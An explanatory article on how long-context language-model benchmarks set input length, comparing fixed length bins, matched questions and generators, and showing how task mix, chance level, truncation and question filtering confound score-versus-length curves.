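# Fixed length bins and adjustable input lengths in long-context benchmarks

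## What long-context benchmarks measure and how they set input length

A long-context benchmark tests how well a language model uses a long input, such as a novel, a stack of contracts or the source code of a large program. Benchmark makers set input length in several ways. Some sort existing documents by length. Others ask the same questions several times, each time with more text around the facts that answer them. Others write a program that generates test items of whatever length the user requests. The choice affects how to interpret a lower score on longer inputs, which may be due to the length itself or to harder questions about the longer documents.

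### Tokens and the context window

Researchers usually measure input length in tokens, the units of text a model reads. A token is usually a word or part of a word, but it can also be a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives averages of about four characters per English token and about 75 words per 100 tokens. Models divide text differently, so the same page can have different token counts for two models.

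Benchmarks also measure length in different units, so their length labels are hard to compare. *Ada-LEval* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses tokens from GPT-4's tokenizer. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses words for English and characters for Chinese. At three-quarters of a word per token, an English input labelled "128k" in LV-Eval is about 170,000 tokens long, a third longer than an input with the same label in Ada-LEval.

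The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the model's own response as part of it, so a tester cannot fill the whole window with input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers, for example, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. ChatGPT had a window of 2,000 tokens when it appeared in November 2022, according to Wang and colleagues. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,000 tokens to a short fairy tale, 4,000 to a research paper, 32,000 to 128,000 to a detective novel of several hundred pages, and 512,000 to a book as long as *Ulysses*.

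Long-context benchmarks measure how well a model uses long inputs, which a buyer can't learn from the size of its context window. The window size is only the amount of text the model will accept, and Anthropic itself warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows.

### The parts of a test item

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, the best-known and simplest long-context test, a tester hides one statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. Greg Kamradt ran the test on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in November 2023. A close forerunner from 2023, which *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?* (2024) credits to Mohtashami and Jaggi, hid a pass key among many repetitions of a sentence about green grass.

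In Kamradt's needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) includes a complete test item based on this needle. The prompt starts with irrelevant text, followed by the needle, more irrelevant text, and the question "What is the best thing to do in San Francisco?"

The item has the three parts that nearly every long-context item has:

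- The context is the long text, needle included. The needle is the evidence, the part of the input needed to answer the question. The irrelevant text around it is distractor text, which a model does not need for the answer. In harder tests the distractors resemble the evidence.
- The question tells the model what to look for.
- The answer is what the grader compares with the model's reply. Here it is the sandwich and the park.

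The input is the context and the question together, although *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses "input" to mean only the question.

The tester lengthens the item by adding irrelevant text, without changing the needle, the question or the answer. Kamradt's program, documented on PyPI's *Needle In A Haystack* page, takes a list of lengths and a list of depths (the needle's position as a percentage of the way through the text) and runs every combination. By default, it reserves 200 tokens for instructions and the model's reply.

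Small choices in such an item can change what it tests. Models are trained on a lot of text about San Francisco, so they could give a plausible reply without using the haystack. *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) includes a variant that moves the sandwich to a place called Thornfield Hollow. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) goes further by hiding a new passphrase of five random characters in each item, which no model can have seen in training. This also simplifies grading, which only has to check whether the reply contains the passphrase. *Forgetting Transformer*, which used the sandwich needle, needed another language model to score each reply from 1 to 10.

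Finding a single needle stopped being hard some time ago. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that models with nearly perfect scores on the plain test scored much lower on more complex tasks. Versions with many needles stayed hard for longer. OpenAI's MRCR test places two, four or eight needles in a long chat conversation, according to EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR* page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026 reports that the model scored 100% on the eight-needle version with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with inputs of 512,000 to one million. A test can no longer separate the best models when they all score near 100%, and *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes many long-context tests as saturated in this way or lacking in robustness.

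### Three questions a user may ask

Someone choosing between two models for 400,000-token case files can compare their scores on the same items at about that length. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra leads the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.5 percentage points in the 256,000 to 512,000 token range and by 22.5 points in the range above it. The reason the longer items are hard matters little for this comparison, because both models were tested on the same ones. The lead may not carry over to a different task.

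**At what length does one model start to fail?** Answering this requires comparing a model's score at one length with its own score at another and deciding what counts as failing. A common approach is to set a threshold and report the effective length, the longest tested length at which the score stays above it. Hsieh and colleagues set theirs at 85.6%, the score of a small model, Llama2-7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. Two of the models they tested in 2024 show that this question and the previous one can have very different answers. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, Mistral-v0.2 fell from 93.6% to 13.8%, while LWM fell only from 82.3% to 65.0%. LWM degraded much less and scored higher than Mistral from 64,000 tokens upwards. But LWM was already below the threshold at 4,000 tokens, while Mistral stayed above it up to 16,000.

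Shortening the input should help if length itself causes the failures, but not if the questions are simply harder. To find out which is true, a tester needs inputs that differ in length and as little else as possible. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) comes close by posing 30 mathematics problems once on their own and once with a long stretch of extra text. Accuracy fell with the extra text, mostly on problems that were already of medium or high difficulty. The models also reasoned more briefly. A few hundred extra tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, so the mere presence of other material seems to do some of the harm, even when the input is not long.

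Most published scores do not come from such experiments. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluations typically treat length as the main sign of difficulty. Across its 6,550 questions on natural documents, doubling the number of dependent reasoning steps was associated with a drop in score comparable to that from doubling the length. The paper makes no causal claim, but the association is still a reason to be suspicious of any curve that plots score against length alone.

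### Confounders and chance level

The trouble with such a curve is confounding. In a long-context benchmark, a confounder is anything that changes along with input length and also affects the score. Hospital stays have the same problem. Patients who spend three weeks in hospital are, on average, in worse health when they leave than patients who spend two days, because sicker people stay longer, not because the long stay made them ill. The confounder is how ill they were on arrival, which changes along with the length of the stay and also affects their health when they leave.

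*CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from their context and apply it. Every model's score falls as contexts get longer, and the paper offers two reasons: models may be limited in reasoning over long text, and longer contexts contain more to learn, which makes the task itself harder. Both are probably true, but the falling scores cannot show how much each contributes.

A score also has to be compared with the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would give. LongBench v2, the successor to LongBench, uses four-option questions, so its chance level is about 25% and a score of 30% is little better than guessing. The five-character passphrase has at least 60 million possibilities, so guessing almost never succeeds, and a score of 30% means that the model found the needle in about three items out of ten.

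The score expected from guessing can change with input length. In one Ada-LEval task, the model picks the best answer to a programming question from a list of candidates. Longer items have more candidates, so guessing would score 26.7% at 1,000 tokens and 1.1% at 16,000. Some of the fall in a model's score on this task would therefore occur even if the model ignored the text.

### Three ways to set the length

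The oldest approach starts from natural documents, such as reports, stories, meeting transcripts and code. Benchmark makers write questions about these documents or reuse existing ones, then sort the items into length bins. A length bin is a range of input lengths for which the benchmark reports one score, such as the 4,000 to 8,000 words of LongBench's middle bin. The task types and scoring rules can stay the same across bins, but the documents, questions and evidence change. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that LongBench v2 uses real documents and does not control length and difficulty separately.

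Matched questions, which are the same at every length level, remove much of that problem. A length level is a preset target for input length. LV-Eval has 1,729 questions and five levels, from 16,000 to 256,000 words, which makes 8,645 contexts. Each question keeps the same answer and supporting documents at every level, while the amount of distractor text grows. A lower score at 256,000 words therefore cannot come from harder questions, but it can come from the distractors, which increase in number and may include more passages that look like the evidence.

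A generator is a program that builds new test items at any length the user requests. The needle test is a very small generator. RULER is a larger one, with tasks that range from finding needles to counting words. *S3Eval* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2023), also larger, fills a table with random entries and has the model work out the result of a database query. Adding rows makes the input longer. A generator keeps the task template and its settings fixed, while the individual items are often new at each length. With enough items, the differences between them average out (Hsieh and colleagues used 500 per task at each length), but averaging cannot remove any extra difficulty that the template and settings themselves add as the input grows.

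These designs can overlap. A generator builds Ada-LEval's programming-question task, but the task uses the same 7,526 questions at every length from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, so its questions are also matched across lengths.

A benchmark can use both a generator and length bins. Whoever runs a generator has to choose the input lengths, so the published results look much like those of any other benchmark. Hsieh and colleagues chose six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Lei and colleagues generated a standard dataset with contexts of 2,000 to 40,000 tokens and in effect used two bins, reporting one score for contexts shorter than 4,000 tokens and another for the rest. MRCR's conversations are also synthetic, and OpenAI reports its scores in bins.

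Benchmarks with fixed length bins and those with adjustable input lengths differ in whether testers can produce new lengths later. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025), which compared ten models with context windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens, had to bring several existing benchmarks to a common limit of 128,000 words, counted by splitting the text at spaces. For the RULER tasks, the testers set the generator to 128,000 and made new items. For MRCR and two tasks built on long documents, they used the existing items and discarded those over the limit. To test at a million words, they could have changed one setting in RULER, but the document tasks would have needed longer documents and people to write questions about them.

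## Natural documents sorted into length bins

LongBench is an early example of a long-context benchmark built mostly from existing material. It contains 4,750 items in 21 English and Chinese datasets. Bai and colleagues took six of the datasets unchanged from earlier research, adapted ten, and made five themselves. The tasks are question answering on one or several documents, summarisation, code completion, a few synthetic puzzles, and few-shot learning, in which the context is a long list of worked examples and the model has to handle one more.

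The adapted datasets are only partly natural. Questions in HotpotQA, for example, require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. Bai and colleagues put the full passages into the context, added unrelated ones until the text reached a maximum length, and shuffled them. For TREC, a few-shot question classification task, they used a random number of examples between 100 and 600. Each item's length was then fixed. *100-LongBench* (2025) criticises fixed lengths because they suit only models with a certain range of context windows and give little indication of the length at which a model would fail.

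### Length and task type in LongBench

In LongBench, the average MultiNews item, which asks for a summary of several news articles about one event, has 2,113 words. The average NarrativeQA item, a question about a novel or film script, has 18,409. Sorting LongBench's items by length would therefore also sort them by task, with news summaries mostly at the short end and stories at the long end.

The scoring rules also differ between tasks. LongBench scores code completion by how closely the model's line matches the real next line, summaries by the word sequences they share with a reference summary, and most answers to questions by the words they share with the reference answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, the strongest model in the 2023 tests, scored 54.7 on LCC, a code completion task averaging 1,235 words, and 23.6 on NarrativeQA, which involves answering questions about novels. The 31-point gap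 cannot be attributed to length alone, because the tasks and their scoring rules are also different.

Bai and colleagues built a second version, LongBench-E, to deal with this. They chose 13 of the English datasets that covered a wide range of lengths (NarrativeQA is not among them) and sampled each one evenly from three bins: up to 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and over 8,000. Most datasets have 100 items per bin, but three had too few long documents to fill the top bin, where MultiNews has 94 items, Qasper 24 and MultiFieldQA 13. They calculated a model's score for each bin by averaging within each of the six task categories and then across the categories, so each category has the same weight at every length.

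| Model (2023) | 0–4k words | 4k–8k words | 8k+ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 51.5 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 44.2 | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k | 37.3 | 32.3 | 29.6 |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 36.9 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama2-7B-chat-4k | 35.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 33.1 | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| XGen-7B-8k | 32.6 | 27.5 | 27.4 |
| InternLM-7B-8k | 30.4 | 23.0 | 23.2 |

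All eight models scored lower in the top bin than in the bottom one. Bai and colleagues treat a steeper drop as a sign of weaker long-context ability. By that measure, ChatGLM2-6B-32k, which lost 1.1 points, did much better than GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, which lost 9.1. The mix of task categories is the same in every bin, so it cannot explain the difference.

The slope in the table is an average over tasks in which a longer input means quite different things, and scores on single tasks do not all follow it. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's score on TREC rose from 57.7 to 75.3 as the inputs grew, probably because longer TREC inputs contain more worked examples. Its score fell from 99.0 to 66.7 on a task in which the model must identify which of 30 passages a summary describes. That task accounts for 2.7 of the 9.1 points the model lost overall.

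Researchers still use LongBench-E, though not always with the original bins. *LinearARD* (2026), which tests a way of extending context windows, keeps the cut-offs of 4,000 and 8,000 but counts tokens instead of words. This change moves some items into a higher bin.

### How LongBench v2 collected longer documents

By late 2024, models could accept far longer inputs than most of those in LongBench. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 new questions on documents of 8,000 to two million words. Each question has four answer options, so the scoring rule and the chance level are the same for every task. The questions are sorted by length into three bins, with 180 in the short bin (under 32,000 words), 215 in the medium bin (32,000 to 128,000 words) and 108 in the long bin (above 128,000 words).

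The questions came from 97 annotators, mostly students and graduates of top universities, who uploaded documents they had read or used and wrote a question about each. An accepted question earned 100 yuan. To get more long documents, the team added 20 yuan for documents of 32,000 to 64,000 words, 40 for those up to 128,000 and 50 for anything longer. This bonus depended on the document's length, regardless of how much of it the question required reading. Hard questions, which at least two of three screening models got wrong and a human reviewer could not solve within ten minutes, earned a separate bonus of 50 yuan.

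Every question also had to pass two filters. First, the three screening models (GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash) tried to answer it. If all three succeeded, the question was too easy and the annotator had to revise it. Then a reviewer with the full document and a search tool tried to answer it. If the reviewer answered correctly within three minutes, the annotator also had to revise it.

Unlike LongBench-E, LongBench v2 did not balance its tasks across length bins. Its questions about code repositories have a median length of 167,000 words, while questions about a single academic text have a median of 14,000. At least 25 of the 50 code questions must therefore be in the long bin, where they make up at least 23% of the questions, compared with 10% in the whole benchmark.

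### Scores by bin in LongBench v2

The *LongBench v2* leaderboard has results for models released up to July 2025. The scores below are percentages of correct answers when the models reason before answering. The experts are the human reviewers, who could give up on a question after 15 minutes.

| | Context window | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 128k | 53.9 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
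| o1-preview (September 2024) | 128k | 62.6 | 53.5 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 128k | 62.2 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 1M | 67.2 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 1M | 68.3 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (July 2025) | 256k | 62.8 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| Human experts | – | 47.2 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Three of the six models did better on the long bin than on the medium one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of all on the longest documents. A note on the leaderboard attributes the lack of a steady decline to the different tasks in each bin.

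The experts' results support this. They did worst on the short bin, which is hard to explain by length. They correctly answered only 22% of the questions that compare several academic papers or textbooks, and at least half of those questions are in the short bin, since their median length is 27,000 words. They correctly answered 89% of the questions about a user's past conversations with a chatbot, which have a median length of 77,000 words.

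A model's lead over the experts controls for difficulty only if people and models find the same tasks hard. Bai and colleagues' results by task suggest that they don't. Models matched or beat the experts on questions about documents and fell furthest behind on tables and other structured data. Bai and colleagues compare o1-preview with the experts and find that it was 15.4 points ahead on short documents and 5.6 behind on medium ones. They conclude that models need better ways to keep reasoning well over longer contexts, but o1-preview was 4.4 points ahead again in the long bin.

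The bins are also too wide for some purposes. *LEAPS* (2026) tested models at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and left LongBench v2 out of that comparison because that benchmark does not support fine steps in length. *LEAPS* used only the long bin of LongBench v2, in a separate test at 512,000 tokens.

### Did the filter let easier questions into the long bin?

The three screening models had context windows of 128,000 tokens. A document in the long bin has more than 128,000 words, or about 170,000 tokens, so it could not fit in the window whole. The team cut the middle out of any document that was too long, which left less than a fifth of a 500,000-word document.

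The filter was stricter for short documents than for long ones. If the team had removed the part of a long document that held the evidence for a question, the three models would have had to guess among four options. The chance that all three guessed correctly is about 1 in 64 if they guess independently, so the question would almost certainly pass the filter, however easy it was for a model that could read the whole document. If the same question came with a short document and each model had a 90% chance of answering it correctly, all three would succeed about 73% of the time, and the annotator would then have to make the question harder.

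The human review should have caught some of these questions, since reviewers had the complete file. Three minutes is long enough to look up a name or a date with a search tool, but not to answer a question that requires reading several chapters, even one that a model with a large context window could answer easily.

How much this matters depends on how often the cut removed the evidence. DeepSeek-R1 also has a 128,000-token window, so it cannot have read the long documents whole, yet it answered 59.3% of the long-bin questions correctly, well above chance and above its own score on the medium bin. Hints in the options or knowledge of the documents may explain some of that score (GPT-4o scored 33.1% across the benchmark with no document), but probably not most of it. Many long-bin questions therefore seem answerable from the text left after the cut. If so, the screening models had a fair attempt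 at those questions.

Some easier questions probably passed the filter. They would mainly help models with context windows large enough to hold the missing text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 71.0% fits that explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.7% fits it much less well, since both models have the same window. Testing the explanation would require rerunning the filter with models that can read every document whole and counting how many questions in each bin now fail it.

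### Comparing models within a bin

Bai and colleagues acknowledge the uneven mix of tasks and advise against comparing one model's scores across bins. They recommend comparing different models within a bin, which is sound because all models in a bin answer the same questions. But they also suggest that if model A leads on short documents and model B leads on long ones, B handles longer tasks better than A.

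That does not follow. Suppose model A scores 80% on question answering (QA) and 40% on code, while model B scores 70% on QA and 60% on code. Neither model's score on either task changes with length. The short bin is 80% QA and 20% code, and the long bin is 20% QA and 80% code.

| | Short bin | Long bin |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 |
| Model B | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 60 = 62 |

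A leads by 4 points on short inputs and trails by 14 on long ones. Comparing slopes would be just as misleading, because length appears to lower A's score by 24 points and B's by only 6.

The reversal comes entirely from the task mix. If *q* is the share of QA questions in a bin, A's lead is 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 30*q* − 20 points, so A is ahead whenever QA makes up more than two-thirds of the bin, whatever the length of the documents. A reversal like this needs models with different strengths and a task mix that changes between bins. LongBench v2's mix does change, and most pairs of models have different strengths.

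B scores higher in the long bin and is the better choice for someone whose long inputs resemble that bin, including its share of code, but A is better for someone whose long inputs are novels.

In one such reversal on the leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.1 points on short documents and 3.7 on medium ones, but trailed by 15.3 on long ones. The long bin has 108 questions, so the gap there is 16 or 17 answers. Pro may well be better with very long inputs. It may also be better at code or some other task common in the long bin. The leaderboard breaks scores down by difficulty and by length, but not by task within each bin, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

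### How LongBench Pro balances its tasks

The most direct fix is to give every bin the same mix of tasks. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) does this with 1,500 items. It covers 25 tasks in two languages (English and Chinese) at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five items for every combination, so each length has 250 items, 10 for each task. If the two models in the example took a test that was half QA and half code at every length, A would score 60 and B 65 throughout, and both lines would correctly be flat.

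The bins are also much narrower than those in LongBench v2, whose long bin runs from 128,000 words to two million. A document belongs to a bin if its length is within 20% of the target, so the 8,000-token bin runs from 6,400 to 9,600 tokens.

Balancing the tasks also balances how much of the document a question requires. Chen and colleagues marked a task as "full" if the answer depends on evidence spread across the whole text and "partial" if one passage is enough. The models they compared scored 7 to 11 points lower on full tasks. If full tasks had been more common among the longer documents, scores would have fallen with length even if length itself had no effect.

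Five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model) drafted questions and answers for each document, and annotators checked and corrected them. In a trial on 50 documents, the time people needed to write questions without the models' drafts rose steeply with document length, while the time for the combined method rose slowly. The difference matters because a balanced benchmark needs as many questions about the longest documents as about the shortest.

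Most of the models in Chen and colleagues' comparison scored lower as documents got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from March 2025 and was the best of the 46 models tested, dropped only slightly, from 74.50 at 8,000 tokens to 71.77 at 256,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that input length within this range is no longer much of a challenge for the best models, and that the remaining difficulty is in complex reasoning about the text.

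GLM-4.6, a Chinese model with a window of 198,000 tokens, had very different results. Without a reasoning phase, it scored 53.74 at 8,000 tokens, 37.73 at 128,000 and 2.55 at 256,000. The last score was for documents cut to 190,000 tokens, close to the limit of its window. When Chen and colleagues cut the same documents to 120,000 tokens, the score rose to 34.14. The questions were the same in both runs and the model had less of the text, so harder questions cannot explain the collapse at 256,000. There was no similar check for the earlier fall from 53.74 to 37.73.

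By November 2026 other researchers were relying on the balance. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) studies harnesses, the software that lets a model read files and call tools. It uses the 115 English items at 32,000 tokens for training and the 115 at 256,000 for testing, leaving out the summaries. The two sets have the same tasks in the same proportions, but this could not prevent a problem with the step limit. With one harness, 54% of the attempts at the long items ran out of allowed steps and scored zero, until the researchers changed the instructions and added a warning about the remaining steps. The resulting low score could have been mistaken for a failure to understand long text.

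### What still differs between balanced bins

LongBench Pro uses different documents and questions at 8,000 tokens than at 256,000, even within a single task, so the questions are not guaranteed to be equally hard at both lengths. In one task, the model must list every misspelled word in a text. A longer text has more words to check and may well have more errors to find. In another, the model must sort documents into groups and give the share of each, which may be harder with more documents.

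Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Jain and Velingker held their synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in other ways. The models they tested in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on several of the basic versions, but their scores fell sharply as the difficulty rose. If the questions in one length bin were harder in the same ways, the lower scores would look like an effect of length.

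Questions in the longest bin could also be easier because of how LongBench Pro filtered them. Annotators normally kept a question only if at least one of the five drafting models got it wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, has a window of 160,000 tokens, so it could not process any document in the top bin whole, as these have at least 205,000. A question could therefore pass because the evidence was outside DeepSeek-V3.2's input, even if the other four models found it easy. The LongBench v2 filter has the same weakness, but it is milder in LongBench Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet could process every document whole.

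If the filter did admit easier questions at 256,000 tokens, they could have offset a real loss from length and helped keep Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores nearly flat. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

LongBench Pro labels each item's difficulty by how many models answered it correctly, so comparing only items with the same label does not fully separate difficulty from length. If models fail a simple question because the document is very long, the question is labeled hard. Comparing "hard" items at 8,000 tokens with "hard" items at 256,000 would then hide some of the effect of length that the comparison was meant to measure. A fair comparison needs either a measure of difficulty that does not depend on document length or the same questions at every length.

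## The same questions asked at several fixed lengths

LV-Eval's matched questions are the same at all five length levels. One asks when the director of the 1961 Tamil film *Nallavan Vazhvan* died. Answering it takes two passages, one naming the director, P. Neelakantan, and one giving his date of death, 4 November 2003. Both passages are in the context at every level, mixed with at least 28 others at the shortest level and many more at the longest.

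The length bins of LongBench Pro contain different questions, so if a model scores 60% in one bin and 50% in a bin of longer documents, a tester can't tell which of the failed questions the model would have answered correctly in a shorter document. When every bin has the same questions, the tester can list the ones the model answered correctly in shorter documents but failed in longer ones. Padding experiments such as FLenQA also use the same questions at several lengths.

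### How LV-Eval builds its contexts

LV-Eval has 11 datasets, six in English and five in Chinese. Yuan and colleagues took the questions for nine of them from existing datasets and wrote one question for each of the other two. Each question in seven of the datasets requires one piece of evidence, while each question in the other four requires several pieces from different places in the text.

They built each context by drawing distractor documents one at a time until the text reached the target length, then shuffled, numbered and joined the documents. The distractors came from other questions in the same source dataset, so they are similar in style but unrelated to the question. Because of the shuffling, the evidence for a question may be near the start at one level and in the middle at another, but these differences should largely average out over many questions. The target lengths are approximate.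 For example, the item about the Tamil film has 21,447 words at the 16,000-word level.

Yuan and colleagues also inserted confusing facts into six of the datasets. These facts resemble the evidence without contradicting it. GPT-4 wrote two for each question, and human annotators corrected them. In one example, the evidence describes Albert Einstein as a founder of modern physics. GPT-4 wrote that Einstein was an Italian astronomer, which conflicts with the evidence, so the annotators changed the name to Albert Beverley.

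The last step replaced keywords, again in six datasets, so that a model could not answer from memory. Annotators wrote 1,924 replacement rules and applied them to the contexts, questions and answers. In one item, the founder of modern physics is Ludwig Beethoven, so "Albert Einstein" is a wrong answer.

The two datasets with a single question each, factrecall-en and factrecall-zh, are needle tests. At each level, Yuan and colleagues put the same fact at 200 evenly spaced positions in text from English books or from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. The benchmark's 1,729 question-answer pairs include each of these two questions 200 times, so it has only 1,331 different questions.

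### Scoring by keywords

Many question-answering benchmarks score replies with F1, which combines the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that are in the reply. F1 treats all words equally, so if the reference is "Attention is all you need", the wrong reply "CNN is all you need" scores 0.80, while "Attention matters" scores only 0.29.

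For most of LV-Eval's datasets, Yuan and colleagues therefore score in two stages. Annotators marked the keywords in each reference answer. A reply that contains fewer than 40% of them in English, or 20% in Chinese, scores zero. Any other reply gets an F1 score that ignores common words such as "the" and "of".

The scoring rule can change how steeply a score falls with length. ChatGLM3-6B-32k, a small model from 2023, can take in only about an eighth of a 256,000-character context. If it answered only from the text, it should score no more than about 12.5% on a dataset whose questions each need one piece of evidence. On one such Chinese dataset, it scored 26.4% at that length under ordinary F1 and 8.4% under the stricter rule. From the shortest length to the longest, its score fell by 60% under ordinary F1 and by 84% under the stricter rule. The fall was smaller under ordinary F1 because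 that rule gave wrong answers some credit at every length.

### Scores at the five levels

The table gives average scores over the 11 datasets, calculated from Yuan and colleagues' results for each dataset. All four models date from 2023 or 2024.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 128k | 42.4 | 40.3 | 39.0 | 35.1 | 22.7 |
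| Llama-3.1-70B | 128k | 37.7 | 37.1 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 15.4 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-32k | 32k | 30.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama3-8B-1M | 1M | 22.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.3 | 12.1 |

ChatGLM3 leads Llama3-8B-1M at the two shortest levels and trails it at the other three. Unlike the reversals in LongBench v2, this one can't come from a change in the mix of tasks.

The likely cause is the size of the context window. When a context was too long for a model, Yuan and colleagues cut out the middle and kept the beginning and end. ChatGLM3 scored 91.5, 89.0, 46.0, 24.0 and 12.5 on factrecall-en at the five levels. Its window holds roughly all of the text at the first two levels, then a half, a quarter and an eighth. The model found nearly every fact that was still in its input, so the fall on this dataset mostly measures the size of its window. This can help in choosing a model for long documents, but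 it isn't evidence that the model gets worse at using the text it receives.

Cutting inputs to fit the context window may also explain some of Llama-3.1-70B's fall in score between 64,000 and 128,000 words. 128,000 English words are about 170,000 tokens, which is more than the model's stated 128k context, though Yuan and colleagues describe the drop as sharp despite that stated support. The steepest fall, from 50.7 to 5.3, was on a Chinese dataset, where length is measured in characters, so this conversion does not apply and the fall may have another cause.

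The averages also give a lot of weight to the two needle questions, which make up 18% of the total because each of the 11 datasets counts equally. Qwen2.5-72B lost 19.7 points between the shortest and longest levels, and more than a third of that loss, 7.4 points, came from these two questions.

### Confusing facts and prior knowledge

Yuan and colleagues tested their additions by removing them and running the models again. These are ChatGLM3's scores on multifieldqa-en-mixup, an English dataset in which each question needs one piece of evidence:

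| Version of the dataset | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 41.5 | 24.3 | 14.3 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Confusing facts only | 32.0 | 19.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| Replaced keywords only | 33.5 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| Both | 25.4 | 12.8 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

The confusing facts alone lowered the model's score by 9.5 points at the shortest level and by almost nothing from 64,000 words upwards. Yuan and colleagues explain that cutting the long contexts removed some of the confusing facts, and that the model's scores there were already low. Between the shortest and longest levels, the model lost 35.2 points without confusing facts and 25.6 with them. The loss was smaller with them because the model started from a lower score, not because it handled long text better.

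The effect varied by model and dataset. Confusing facts lowered the scores of the other four models in this comparison by 0.5 to 4.9 points at the shortest level. On hotpotwikiqa-mixup, whose questions need several pieces of evidence, confusing facts alone made little consistent difference.

Replacing keywords matters because a model may otherwise answer from memory without using the context. When Yuan and colleagues asked the questions in hotpotwikiqa-mixup with no context, Yi-6B-200k scored 16.1 on the original questions and 6.1 after the replacement. Answers from memory raise the minimum score at every length, as guessing does in a multiple-choice test.

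Models can score well on the original Chinese needle test without finding the answer in the text. ChatGLM3 scored 63.2 at 16,000 characters and 58.2 at 256,000, even though most of the longer text did not fit in its window, probably because it already knew who Einstein was. When keywords were replaced, its score fell from 91.8 at 16,000 characters to 8.5 at 256,000. When confusing facts were also added, it scored no higher than 12.5 at any length.

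### L-CiteEval's sets for length and difficulty

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from difficulty in *L-CiteEval* by building a test set for each. The benchmark divides each context into numbered chunks, asks the model to cite the chunks that support its answer, and scores the answer and the citations separately.

The main benchmark has 2,080 items in length bins, with different questions in each bin. The Length set instead uses the same questions at each length, padding them up to 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens with text from other items in the source datasets. To keep the padding from affecting the answers, Tang and colleagues used a program to find names of people, places and organisations, and discarded any padding that shared more than five with the original item.

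The Hardness set sorts questions into easy, medium and hard groups by how well GPT-4o answered them, and uses the same padding for each group. The table shows results for HotpotQA's two-passage questions. The scores measure recall, which is how much of the correct answer the reply contains.

| Model (2024) | Up to 8k | 8k–16k | 16k–32k | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 95.3 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
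| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.4 | 90.3 | 85.3 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3 | 81.0 | 67.8 | 88.8 | 82.3 | 63.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B lost 17.5 points as the context grew, while the two stronger models lost 4 to 6. The conference version, *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), concludes that open models are more vulnerable to irrelevant text and that GPT-4o's performance declines very little.

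That conclusion overstates how well GPT-4o did. On HotpotQA, it lost slightly more than Llama-3.1-70B. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, its answers stayed about as good at every length, but its citation score fell from 62.1 to 33.3. GPT-4o may have memorized some of the stories. Longer contexts also contain more chunks, which makes citing the right one harder.

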